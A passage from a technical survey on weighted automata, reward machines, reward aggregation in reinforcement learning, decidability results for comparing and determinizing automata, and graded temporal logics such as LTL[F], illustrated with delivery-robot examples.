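Droste and Meinecke (2010), in *Describing Average- and Longtime-Behavior by Weighted MSO Logics*, address such cases with weaker structures. A valuation monoid keeps ⊕ but replaces ⊙ with a function *val* that takes a whole finite sequence of weights. Under the definition in *Conway and iteration hemirings* (2013), *val* must map a one-weight sequence to that weight and any sequence containing **0** to **0**. It need not be associative or distributive. With the supremum as ⊕ and the average as *val*,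 the word *td* has the value max(2.5, 4.5) = 4.5. A version for infinite sequences covers the limit average, and *Describing weighted safety with weighted LTL over product ω-valuation monoids* (2023) builds a weighted LTL on that version.

With this extra generality, merging runs that reach the same state may give a wrong answer when distributivity fails, so the matrix method no longer works in general. Logics also need further algebraic assumptions to match the automata.

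Discounting requires a smaller change. In *Weighted Automata and Weighted Logics with Discounting*, Droste and Rahonis (2007) keep the semiring but discount each weight according to its position before combining it with the others, and they give a corresponding logic.

### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, the usual counterpart of a weighted automaton is the reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines* as a finite set of states with a start state, possibly some terminal states, a transition function and an output function. At each step, the transition function takes the current state and the set of true propositions and returns the next state. In a *simple* reward machine, the output function returns a numerical reward that depends on the machine's state and the propositions. In the general version, it assigns each machine state a reward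 function, so the reward can also depend on the environment's state and the agent's action.

In one example of a reward machine, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in that state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration at any time ends the episode with no reward.

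A learner that knows the reward machine's structure can use each real step to update its estimates for every machine state. For example, if the robot walks from one room to another without coffee, the learner can also work out what reward the same walk would have earned with coffee.

A simple reward machine is a deterministic weighted automaton whose weights are the rewards. The machine only emits the rewards, and the learner adds them up. Each word has just one run, so ⊕ is not needed to combine runs. With discounting, the machine is the deterministic Disc-automaton of the previous section, so its return cannot express "the robot answers infinitely often".

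*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) allows nondeterministic machines, in which the agent picks the machine's next state along with its own action. The agent must choose before it knows what comes next, whereas a nondeterministic weighted automaton takes the value of whichever run turns out best. The difference matters because some nondeterministic min-plus automata have no deterministic equivalent.

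### Emitted rewards and returns

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. Suppose the agent should receive 1 on its first visit to the mail room, 2 on its second, and so on. A simple reward machine with n states and m possible label sets can emit at most n × m different numbers, so it must eventually give the wrong reward.

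But if the manager wants the *return* to equal the number of visits, a machine with one state can do this by emitting 1 at each visit. Without discounting, the learner's sum after ten visits is 10, whereas the first scheme would have produced 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The learner counts the visits by summing the rewards, so the machine doesn't have to count them as long as each visit adds the same amount. If only the first three visits should count, the machine needs four states. No finite machine can give a return of k² for k visits in k steps, because its rewards are bounded and the return therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

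With a discount factor of 0.9, the return of the one-state machine stays below 10 however often the robot visits, so it is no longer a count.

### Which totals allow a Bellman recursion

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state s from the next reward r and the value of the next state s′. When the strategy is fixed and nothing is random, the equation is v(s) = r + γv(s′), where γ is the discount factor. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that many operations besides addition allow this kind of recursion. Their method needs a summary of the future rewards, a rule that updates the summary with one more reward, and a function that turns the summary into a value.

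| Aggregation | Summary, with its starting value | Update with reward r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s = 0 | r + γs | s |
| Discounted maximum | m = −∞ | max(r, γm) | m |
| Range | m = −∞, l = ∞ | max(r, m), min(r, l) | m − l |
| Mean | length n = 0, sum s = 0 | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | n = 0, s = 0, sum of squares q = 0 | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

The median is not on the list, because no summary of bounded size determines it.

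A recursion that evaluates a given strategy does not always find the best one. Suppose the robot takes one step with reward 0 to a junction, where it can make either one delivery with reward 3 or two deliveries with reward 2.5 each. The single delivery has the higher mean reward per step from the junction (3 against 2.5), but the two deliveries have the higher mean from the start (5/3 against 3/2). Tang and colleagues state their optimality equation for a strategy that is best from every state, and no such strategy exists here. The discounted sum avoids this problem because a better continuation always improves the total.

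Tang and colleagues kept the rewards fixed in their experiments and changed only the aggregation. In a simulated moon landing, the discounted sum produced a smooth descent. The discounted maximum produced aggressive thrusting and a higher risk of crashing, while the minimum produced a cautious descent. Subtracting the variance from the sum made the lander stay in the air until the mission ended, because both good and bad landings involve large rewards that raise the variance. The designers presumably wanted a steadier landing, so this aggregation fails the second test for a graded language.

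They also trained an investing agent on 11 stock-market sector indices, using the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Optimising this ratio directly gave an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 on the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively, so the ranking is uncertain.

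### Chance and the expected maximum

The table covers a single sequence of rewards, but in an MDP the learner also has to average over chance. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give three conditions that together guarantee a Bellman recursion:

- The probabilities of the next state depend on the past only through a summary that the agent can update at each step.
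- An associative operation ∗ builds the return from one term per step, and each term depends on the past only through such a summary.
- The rule F for averaging over chance gives the same result in two stages as in one, and F(u ∗ Y) depends only on u and F(Y), where u is a known term and Y is the uncertain rest.

To find the best strategy as well, they require that improving the remainder always improves the whole, a property the mean lacked at the junction. The condition on F(u ∗ Y) plays the same role as distributivity in a semiring, since it lets a single number summarise many possible futures. Expectation with addition satisfies it, because E(u + Y) = u + E(Y). So does the risk-sensitive average (1/β) log E(exp(βY)). For a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, this average is about 0.69 at β = −1, compared with an expectation of 5.

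Expectation with the maximum does not satisfy it. Suppose the manager scores the robot by the heaviest parcel it delivers in a shift. For its last delivery, the robot can take a 6 kg parcel or a closed crate that contains either a 10 kg parcel or nothing, with equal probability. If it has delivered nothing, the 6 kg parcel is better, with an expected score of 6 against 5. If it has already delivered 8 kg, the 6 kg parcel leaves the score at 8, while the crate gives 10 or 8, an average of 9. The best choice therefore depends on the past, even though the robot's position and options are the same.

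*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a recursion that takes the larger of the immediate reward and the discounted expected future value. After an 8 kg delivery, and without discounting, it gives max(8, 6) = 8 for the parcel and max(8, 5) = 8 for the crate, so it misses the crate's advantage. *To the Max* (2024) solves the problem by adding a variable that carries information about past rewards, and proves a Bellman-like equation for the enlarged state. If only finitely many weights are possible, a reward machine can do the same for an undiscounted shift. It stores the heaviest delivery so far and emits only the improvement, which is 8 for the first parcel and 2 more if the crate contains 10 kg. The rewards then sum to the maximum, and ordinary learning algorithms apply.

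If this extra state consists of accumulated rewards, the robot still needs access to its rewards after training, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out. A learned reward model can supply them. With a reward machine, the robot needs the labels instead.

### Noisy rewards and raw observations

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, replace each number a reward machine outputs with a probability distribution. In their example, an agent sells ore at a price that varies with its purity and the market. Two machines that emit the same expected reward at every step, for every label sequence, lead to the same optimal strategy, so a learner only has to find the expected values. This result depends on adding the rewards and can fail if they are combined by taking the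 maximum. A 5 kg parcel and a crate equally likely to hold 0 or 10 kg have the same expected weight, but after an 8 kg delivery the expected maximum is 8 kg with the parcel and 9 kg with the crate.

The input to a reward machine can change too. Ordinary reward machines need a labelling function, which someone has to write for each environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) instead label the transitions directly with conditions on the raw state, such as "the battery is below 10%". Exactly one transition must apply in every situation. They prove that, when the machine is given, their learning algorithm converges to an optimal strategy under the same conditions as standard Q-learning. A second algorithm infers the machine during training, using either conditions that the user supplies or templates whose numbers it fills in.

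## What cannot be computed about weighted automata

A manager who replaces one graded specification with another needs to know how the two compare on every word, including words that nobody has tried. An automaton A is *included* in an automaton B if

L_A(w) ≤ L_B(w) for every word w.

The earlier comparison of a motor's design (A) with its energy limit (B) tested inclusion, and a design that passes refines the specification. If each automaton is included in the other, they are *equivalent*. After cutting a twelve-state specification down to four states, someone needs an equivalence check to be sure that it still means the same. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) also lists a use in economics, verifying agents that maximise their rewards in auctions and online protocols.

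For deterministic automata A and B with sums or discounted sums, it is easy to check that A never gives a word a higher value than B does. An algorithm runs A and B side by side, subtracts B's weight from A's at each step, and searches a finite graph for a path with a positive total. The method still works if A has several runs on a word, because all of them have to stay at or below B's only run. It fails if B has several runs, because only one of them has to be high enough, and which one may depend on the whole word.

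Min-plus automata, which give a word the lowest total weight of any of its runs, raise the same difficulty with the inequality reversed. Daniel Krob proved in 1994 that no algorithm decides inclusion for them. His proof is algebraic and starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers. *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2020) gives a more direct proof that uses only machines.

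### A counter machine inside an automaton

A two-counter machine is a program with two counters, x and y, that start at 0. Each line either adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, jumps to another line, jumps to one of two lines depending on whether a counter is 0, or halts. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts with both counters at 0.

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman turn any such program into a min-plus automaton that reads logs. A log lists the commands in the order of execution, with the direction of each jump. The automaton assigns the value 1 to the correct log of a run that halts with both counters at 0, and a value of 0 or less to every other word. An algorithm that could decide whether every word has a value below 1 would therefore decide whether the program halts with both counters at 0.

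A finite automaton cannot store the counters in its states, but the running total of a branch can hold one counter. Because the cheapest run sets the value, a single branch that detects an error is enough to bring the cost down to 0 or less. The automaton has five branches:

- The command checker follows the order of the program's lines. It adds 1 for a proper halt at the end and 0 for everything else, so a log with a command out of place costs 0.
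- Each counter has a positive-jump checker. For x, its total starts at 1 and rises and falls with x, so it always equals x + 1. Wherever the log contains a jump for "x is not 0", an extra run splits off, subtracts 1 and stays at that total. If x was in fact 0, the extra run costs 0.
- Each counter also has a zero-jump checker, whose total for x equals 1 − x. Wherever the log contains a jump for "x is 0", an extra run splits off and keeps its total, which is 0 or less if x was positive. This branch also catches a log that halts with x above 0.

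Their example is a five-line program:

1. If x = 0, go to line 5; otherwise go to line 2.
2. Subtract 1 from x.
3. Add 1 to y.
4. Go to line 1.
5. Halt.

Since x starts at 0, the correct log is "go to 5, halt", and it costs 1. One false log is "go to 2, subtract from x, add to y, go to 1, go to 5, halt". Its lines are in a possible order, so the command checker gives it cost 1. But x was 0 at the first jump, so the positive-jump checker for x has a run with cost 1 − 1 = 0, and the log's value is at most 0.

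This proof needs only the weights −1, 0 and 1 and a two-letter alphabet. Inclusion stays undecidable even without negative weights. Adding 1 to every weight raises the value of an n-letter word by n, so every word had value at most 0 before the change exactly when every n-letter word has value at most n after it. Suppose a robot spends 0, 1 or 2 minutes on each task, depending on the route it has chosen, and knows the whole task list in advance. No algorithm can decide for every such robot whether it can finish any list of n tasks within n minutes.

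Equivalence is at least as hard to decide as inclusion. Let C be an automaton that first chooses whether to run A or B, so that it gives each word the smaller of their two values. C is equivalent to B exactly when A never gives a word a smaller value than B does, so an algorithm for equivalence would also decide inclusion.

Universality is the problem of deciding whether every word reaches a threshold. For limit averages, *Mean-payoff Automaton Expressions* (2010) relates this problem to a game in which one player writes the word without seeing the opponent's moves, and the opponent picks the automaton's run. No algorithm can decide who wins such games.

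### Which questions have algorithms

The table gives the results for the three value functions that accumulate weights. The results for sums apply to finite words and come from Almagor and colleagues. Most of the others come from *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK*. "Reaches v" means "has a value of at least v" or, in a min-plus automaton, "has a cost of at most v".

| Question | Deterministic, all three | Nondet. sum | Nondet. limit average | Nondet. discounted sum |
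|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness: does no word reach v? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Universality: does every word reach v? | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Undecidable | Open; decidable for λ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … |
| Inclusion | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Undecidable | Open; decidable for the same λ |
| Equivalence | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Undecidable | Open; decidable for the same λ |

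Small changes to a question can affect whether it is decidable. If a min-plus automaton has no negative weights, universality is PSPACE-complete, because a run that has passed the threshold can never come back under it, so an algorithm can drop that run. For limit averages, no algorithm decides whether every word has a value of at least v, but *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) lists the version with "more than v" as open. Engineers can also test for simulation, a stricter, decidable comparison that matches two automata step by step.

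All the questions in the table become easy once someone has found an equivalent deterministic automaton. Some nondeterministic automata have none.

### The smaller of two counts

Suppose a company services the delivery robot under two tariffs. One charges a euro per delivery (*a*) and the other a euro per charging stop (*b*). At the end of the month, the company bills the lower total. A min-plus automaton with two one-state branches computes the bill. One branch counts the *a*'s, the other counts the *b*'s, and the automaton returns the minimum over the two runs, min(#a, #b).

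Suppose a deterministic machine tracks both totals at once. On *aab* they are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). To save memory, the machine can charge the amount common to both totals and store only the difference. The stored pairs are then (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), with charges of 0, 0 and 1. The charges add up to the right bill, but the machine needs a separate state for each difference, and the difference can reach n after n deliveries.

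No other finite deterministic automaton can compute the bill either. Suppose one with ten states did. Two of the eleven words consisting only of 0 to 10 deliveries would lead to the same state, for example *a*³ and *a*⁷. Both words have a bill of 0, so the machine's total is the same after each. If seven charging stops follow, the machine must give both months the same bill, but the correct bills are 3 and 7. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

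A growing difference between the totals of two runs is a problem only if the run with the higher total can later have the lower one. If one tariff charged 1 per event and the other 2, the difference would grow for ever, but a deterministic machine could ignore the more expensive tariff because it can never become the cheaper one. A min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is a bound K such that no run whose total is more than K above the lowest can later have the lowest total.

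### Finding out whether a deterministic version exists

In the 1990s, Mehryar Mohri raised the problem of deciding whether a min-plus automaton has an equivalent deterministic one. For about thirty years, researchers could solve it only for automata with a restricted number of runs per word. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) solved it for all min-plus automata in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*.

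To decide whether a weighted automaton has a deterministic equivalent, the algorithm runs two searches in parallel. The first goes through all deterministic automata and compares each with the given one, which is possible because equivalence is decidable when one of the two automata is deterministic. This search finds a deterministic equivalent if one exists. The second looks for a finite proof that recoverable gaps grow without limit. Exactly one of the searches succeeds, so the algorithm always halts.

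The hard part was showing that such a finite proof exists whenever the automaton has no deterministic equivalent. The usual method in automata theory is to find a block of the word that widens the gap and repeat it. In a min-plus automaton, repetition may create a lower-weight path that closes the gap again. The paper gives a three-state automaton in which the word *ba b²a b³a b⁴a b⁵a* raises one state's weight 5 above the others. Raising it to 6 takes the block *b⁶a*, and no shorter word works. Each further increase needs a longer block, so repeating one fixed block does not keep widening the gap.

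To handle such cases, the proof adds letters called cactus letters. A cactus letter stands for many repetitions of a word that leads a set of states back into itself, where the lowest-weight cycle has weight 0. It keeps a transition between two states only if the transition's weight stays bounded however often the word repeats. Cactus letters can contain other cactus letters, so they can describe nested repetition. A single word over this larger alphabet then represents recoverable gaps of every size.

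The two searches come with no limit on their running time. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, February 2026) gave the first such limit. Its algorithm computes a number that the recoverable gaps cannot exceed if a deterministic equivalent exists, and then checks for a larger gap. The running time is primitive recursive, meaning that a program can fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. This class includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height, so the result doesn't yet give a practical method. The best lower bound in the 2025 paper is that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE.

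### Discounting and the fraction 1/n

Discounting limits how far a run can recover, because later weights count for less. Suppose the two tariffs discount each charge by λ per event. Let g be the delivery total minus the charging total after k events, divided by λᵏ so that the next charge counts as 1. A delivery changes g to (g + 1)/λ, and a charging stop changes it to (g − 1)/λ. The rest of the month can shift the balance by at most 1/(1 − λ), measured on the same scale as g.

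With λ = 1/2, a first delivery makes g equal to 2, which is also the most that later charges can make up. So if the first event is a delivery, the delivery tariff costs at least as much as the charging tariff, and if it is a charging stop, the reverse is true. Because the first event decides the comparison, three states are enough.

With λ = 2/3, the limit is 3, and the events *abbab* produce the gaps 3/2, 3/4, −3/8, 15/16 and −3/32. The denominator doubles at each step, as in the earlier threshold example with the same λ, so no gap repeats. The gap g stays within the limit for ever if a charging stop follows each positive gap and a delivery follows each negative one. Each gap needs its own state, because g equals the difference between the remaining cost if only charging stops follow and the remaining cost if only deliveries follow. A discount factor of 0.9 leads to the same problem, with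 powers of 9 as denominators.

*Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) proves that if λ = 1/n for a whole number n ≥ 2, every discounted-sum automaton in which no run can get stuck has a deterministic equivalent. For any other rational λ, some automaton has none. The factors 1/n are called integral because the literature often divides by n instead of multiplying by 1/n. For these factors, all recoverable gaps are multiples of one fixed fraction, so only finitely many fit under the limit. The deterministic automaton may still be exponentially larger than the original.

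The same distinction between discount factors matters when a user wants grades instead of exact values. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) studies finite automata that sort discounted sums into bins such as "poor", "fair" and "good". These automata exist for every choice of rational boundaries between bins only if λ = 1/n. For other discount factors, no one has characterised which boundaries work.

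If runs can get stuck, even an automaton with an integral discount factor may have no deterministic equivalent. *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (Almagor and Dafni, 2023) shows that an algorithm can test whether one exists, using at most exponential memory. One of the paper's examples fits an idle robot that can either stand by, at a cost of 2 per step, or switch off for good, at a single cost of 3. Once off, it cannot answer a request. With λ = 1/3, standing by always costs less than 3 in total, so it is always the better choice. With λ = 1/2, standing by can cost almost 4, so switching off at once is cheaper if the wait is long and no request comes, but impossible if one does. In this second case, no deterministic equivalent exists.

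### Hitting a target exactly

For discount factors other than 1/n, the difficulty comes down to the *target discounted-sum problem*, which asks, for a rational discount factor λ and rational numbers a, b and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, show that an algorithm for universality or inclusion would solve it. They build an automaton with two branches of opposite weights, so that a word whose sum differs from t by d has runs with values d and −d. One of these values is below 0 unless d = 0, so every word has a run with a value below 0 exactly when no sequence has sum t.

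With weights 0 and 1 and λ ≥ 1/2, the problem is easy because every number from 0 to 1/(1 − λ) is the sum of some sequence. For smaller λ, at most one sequence sums to the target, and one can construct it step by step. For example, when λ = 2/5, the largest possible sum is 5/3. If the amount still needed is at least 1, the next weight has to be 1, and otherwise it has to be 0. Subtracting the weight and multiplying by 5/2 gives the new amount.

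For the target 25/21, the amounts alternate between 25/21 and 10/21, so the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is a solution. For 6/5, the amount stays within range for 13 steps and then rises to about 1.97, so there is no solution. For other targets, the amounts could stay in range forever without repeating. A solution would then exist, but the procedure would never halt to confirm it.

Boker, Henzinger and Otop solve the target discounted-sum problem for λ = 1/n, for finite sequences, and for infinite sequences that eventually repeat. The general problem was still open as of September 2026, according to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026). An algorithm for discounted-sum inclusion would settle it.

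The problem is easier when a finite Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines the next state, generates the sequence. Bertrand and colleagues can then compute the exact probability of hitting the target. They prove that the solutions whose remaining amounts never settle into a finite set have total probability zero, and a finite automaton recognises all the others. The result also lets them approximate, to any precision, the probability that the discounted sum exceeds a threshold.

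In an MDP, the robot's choices make part of the problem hard again. Bertrand and colleagues can compute the highest probability of hitting the target when strategies have finite memory, but not when memory is unrestricted. In one of their examples, an infinite-memory strategy hits the target with probability 1, while every finite-memory strategy hits it with probability 0.

### Rewards before the end of the word

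A learning agent needs each reward as it acts. If it chooses the automaton's run itself, as in omega-regular decision processes, it must choose before seeing the rest of the word. This changes the specification, because the automaton values a word by its best run in hindsight. Suppose each month has either 30 deliveries and 10 charging stops or the reverse, with equal probability. The automaton takes the lower bill, which is 10 in both cases. An agent that must pick its tariff on the first day pays 10 or 30, an average of 20. Almagor and Dafni note that determinization is closely related to minimising regret, the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight.

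A designer could instead give the whole reward at the end of the month, which produces the right value but no guidance along the way. If episodes have limited length, a larger reward machine can give rewards at every step. Over 100 events, the difference between the two undiscounted totals lies between −100 and 100, so 201 states are enough to give the correct rewards. The number of states grows with the length of the episode.

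Boker and Henzinger show that for every ε > 0, a discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic approximation whose value is within ε on every word, however long. Their construction rounds the gaps to a fixed resolution, and discounting keeps the rounding errors from accumulating. The resulting automaton is exponential in the number of states and in the number of binary digits of precision, and they prove that no construction can avoid this in general. Because of the ε bound, the approximation ranks any two strategies correctly if their expected returns differ by more than 2ε. Automata that use sums or limit averages do not always have such an approximation.

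## Quality operators and averages in LTL

Many comparisons between weighted automata are undecidable, but a graded logic can avoid this problem if each formula has only finitely many possible values. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2013) introduced such a logic, LTL[F], in *Formalizing and reasoning about quality*. Here F is a set of functions that the user chooses, not the operator "eventually". Each function takes one or more numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number in the same range, and formulas use these functions as connectives.

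### Definition

An LTL[F] formula is true, false, a basic proposition, or a larger formula of the form f(φ₁, …, φₖ), X φ or φ U ψ, where f is a function from F. Let val(φ, i) stand for the satisfaction value of φ at step i of a word. True has value 1 and false has value 0. The other rules are:

- val(p, i) is 1 if the proposition p is true at step i, and 0 otherwise.
- val(f(φ₁, …, φₖ), i) = f(val(φ₁, i), …, val(φₖ, i)).
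- val(X φ, i) = val(φ, i + 1).
- val(φ U ψ, i) is the maximum, over all steps j ≥ i, of the smaller of two numbers: the value of ψ at j, and the lowest value of φ from i up to, but not including, j.

It follows that F φ has the highest value that φ takes from now on, and G φ has the lowest. "And", "or" and "not" are again the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x, so x → y is max(1 − x, y). With only these functions, LTL[F] is ordinary LTL. The two most useful additions are a factor that scales a value down and a weighted average:

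∇_λ x = λx  and  x ⊕_λ y = λx + (1 − λ)y, with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the manager wants the delivery robot to be at the caller's door in the same step as the call and to stay for a second step, so that the caller can unload. Prompt arrival matters three times as much as staying. Almagor and colleagues use a formula of this shape for a scheduler that grants requests:

G(request → (answer ⊕_{3/4} X answer)).

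| Step | Trace A | Value of the part inside G | Trace B | Value of the part inside G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request, answer | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 | request, answer | 1 |
| 1 | answer | 1 (no request) | answer | 1 |
| 2 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | request, answer | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | request | 0 + 1/4 = 1/4 |
| 4 | – | 1 | answer | 1 |
| 5 onwards | – | 1 | – | 1 |

The formula's value is 3/4 on trace A, where the robot leaves the second caller too early, and 1/4 on trace B, where it arrives a step late.

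Suppose *service* and *charge* are formulas that grade punctuality and battery level. Because conjunction takes the minimum, G ¬corridor ∧ (service ⊕_{2/3} charge) is 0 on every trajectory that enters the closed corridor, however good the service. Within the average, a full battery can make up for a late answer. The formula removes the incentive to take the shortcut that the hand-written reward in the first section encouraged. After one visit to the corridor, however, the value stays at 0 whatever happens next, so the formula gives no reason to avoid a second visit.

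Scaling can also reveal when a specification holds only because nothing happened. If nobody ever calls the robot, the request formula has value 1. Almagor and colleagues add a conjunct of the form ¬∇_{3/4} G ¬request, which has value 1 if some request occurs and 1/4 if none does, so a run without requests can score at most 1/4.

### Counting late answers

Because G takes a minimum, the value of the request formula depends only on the worst-served request. A robot that neglects one caller out of 100 gets 0, the same as a robot that neglects all of them. So the formula does not distinguish between the two failing robots in the first section, one of which was late once and the other every time.

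A longer LTL[F] formula can separate them. Let *late* again mean that a request arrives and no answer comes within three steps, and let inc(x) = min(1, x + 1/100). Start with c₀ = false and define

cₖ = F(late ∧ inc(X cₖ₋₁)).

Each level finds the next late answer and adds 1/100, so c₁₀₀ is the number of late answers divided by 100, capped at 1. The formula ¬c₁₀₀ gives the first robot 0.99 and the second 0. This one formula replaces the separate formulas that plain LTL needed for each threshold. But it needs 100 nested levels for a shift of 100 requests, and no formula of this kind can count without limit.

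### Finitely many values

Almagor and colleagues prove that a formula of length n has at most 2ⁿ possible values, where the length counts every proposition and every operator. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

1. A proposition has length 1 and two possible values.
2. If f combines parts of lengths n₁, …, nₖ, the parts have at most 2^{n₁} × … × 2^{nₖ} combinations of values. This is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹, because f itself adds 1 to the length.
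3. X φ has the same possible values as φ.
4. φ U ψ only selects among values that φ and ψ already have, so its number of values is at most the sum of theirs.

The bound cannot be much lower. With equal weights, the propositions in the formula p₁ ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ (p₃ ⊕ …)) act like binary digits at the first step, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With only ten propositions, the formula can take more than 500 values.

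Because each formula has only finitely many possible values, every threshold question can be translated into ordinary LTL. The value of φ U ψ is at least c exactly when "φ has value at least c" holds until "ψ has value at least c" does. For a function f, the translation lists every combination of argument values for which f is at least c and joins them with "or". The resulting LTL formula can be exponentially longer than the original, so Almagor and colleagues build an automaton directly.

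Each state of this automaton assigns a value to every subformula. The assignments must agree with the functions in F, and successive states must agree on the temporal operators. For F answer, the rule is

value now = max(answer now, value at the next step).

This rule alone would let a run assign 1 to F *answer* forever even if no answer occurs. The acceptance condition prevents this by requiring F *answer* and *answer* to have the same value at infinitely many steps. The threshold determines only which states a run may start in. The automaton has at most 2^{n²} states, and an algorithm can generate them as needed instead of storing them all.

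The value of a system is the value of its worst run. To check that it is at least t, a model checker looks for a run with a value below t. Model checking is PSPACE-complete and synthesis takes doubly exponential time, as for LTL, provided that the functions in F are not too hard to compute. In *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness*, Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2021) extend quality operators to a logic about the strategies of several agents and show that its model checking is also decidable.

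Comparing two specifications is also decidable, which is not the case for many weighted automata. The formula φ₁ ⊕_{1/2} ¬φ₂ has the value 1/2 + (val(φ₁) − val(φ₂))/2, so an algorithm that finds its maximum over all words also finds the largest amount by which φ₁ can exceed φ₂. This takes only polynomial memory. Someone who simplifies a graded formula can therefore check whether the new version differs from the old one, and by how much.

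In exchange, LTL[F] is limited in what it can express. For any formula and threshold, the set of words whose value is above the threshold is definable in LTL, so no formula can grade a run by its long-run share of answered requests, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Expected value and guaranteed value

Grading a controller by its worst run is harsh if the environment is random instead of hostile. In *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, Almagor and Kupferman (2016) distinguish three ways to grade a controller. Its worst-case value is its lowest value over all input sequences. Its almost-sure value is the highest value that it reaches or exceeds with probability 1. Its expected value is its average value over the random inputs.

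The value a scheduler can guarantee against a hostile environment can differ from the value it can achieve almost surely against a random one. Suppose a specification gives weight 2/3 to granting each request at once and 1/3 to keeping the grant for two steps. It also requires that if requests eventually stop for ever, the scheduler must never have granted two steps in a row. A hostile environment can stop sending requests, so the scheduler has to avoid double grants and gets at most 2/3. If a request arrives with a fixed positive probability at every step, requests stop for ever with probability 0, so the scheduler can always grant two steps and get 1 almost surely.

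The expected value can favour a different strategy from the other two. In another of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, a hard-drive controller should close a connection as early as possible, but more data arrives in the second cycle with probability p. The controller must decide in the first cycle whether to close the connection.

| Strategy | Value if data arrives | Value if no data arrives | Guaranteed value | Expected value |
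|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Wait one cycle | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 |

If p is below 1/3, closing at once has the higher expected value. With p = 0.1, closing at once averages 0.9 and waiting averages 0.55, but closing at once loses the data in one run out of ten. Waiting has the better guarantee for every value of p.

A designer can also ask for the highest expected value among the controllers that stay above a threshold with probability 1. Suppose a server sends four messages over a channel that is noisy with probability p at each message. A plain message scores 1 on a clear channel and 0 on a noisy one, while an encoded message always scores 3/4. The total value is the average of the four scores. With p = 0.1, encoding no messages gives an expected value of 0.9 but guarantees no value above 0. If the designer requires a value of at least 1/3, the server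 has to encode two messages, which guarantees 3/8 and lowers the expected value to 0.825. Encoding all four always gives 0.75. When p is 1/4 or more, encoding all four is at least as good as any other choice in both expected and guaranteed value.

To find the best controller, Almagor and Kupferman build a deterministic parity automaton for each possible value of the formula and run them all alongside the random environment, which gives an MDP. Every run eventually stays in one region of the MDP, and each region has a highest value that the controller can secure there with probability 1. The construction assigns this value as the reward at every step in the region, so the long-run average reward equals the region's value. Standard algorithms find the best region to head for, and once there, the controller follows a strategy that secures the value. The procedure takes doubly exponential time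 in the length of the formula, as LTL synthesis does, and adding a threshold doesn't change this bound.

The same approach can handle assumptions about the environment. The robot vacuum cleaner in the first section could satisfy "if the assumption holds, the robot does its job" by making the assumption false. Almagor and Kupferman maximise the expected value over only the runs on which the assumption holds, so a run that violates it does not count as a success. Their algorithm returns the MDP to its initial state whenever the assumption is certain to fail. They also require the assumption to concern only the inputs.

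### Averages over a whole run

The server's formula averages four scores by including a copy of the score for each step. Averaging over an endless run this way would need infinitely many copies, so researchers have added averaging operators to temporal logic.

Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, keep the pass-or-fail verdict but let formulas refer to accumulated numbers. The model has numeric variables, such as the energy gained or lost at each step. Sum(v) ≥ c and Avg(v) ≥ c concern the total and the average of v from the start up to the current step. LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c and LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c concern the lower and upper long-run averages over the whole run. In one of their examples, a system must always have at least 95% correct outputs so far and never run out of energy:

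AG(Avg(correct) ≥ 0.95 ∧ Sum(energy) ≥ 0).

The prefix A means "on every run". An error at any of the first 19 steps violates the formula, because even at step 19 a single error lowers the average to about 0.947. A system with no earlier errors can make one error at step 20 or later without violating it.

*Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) defines a formula's value as an average, taken either over the long run or within an until operator.

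| Logic | Model checking |
|---|---|
| LTL[F], averages over a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with Sum(v) ≥ c or Avg(v) ≥ c | Undecidable |
| CTL, a logic that quantifies over runs, with the same assertions | Undecidable |
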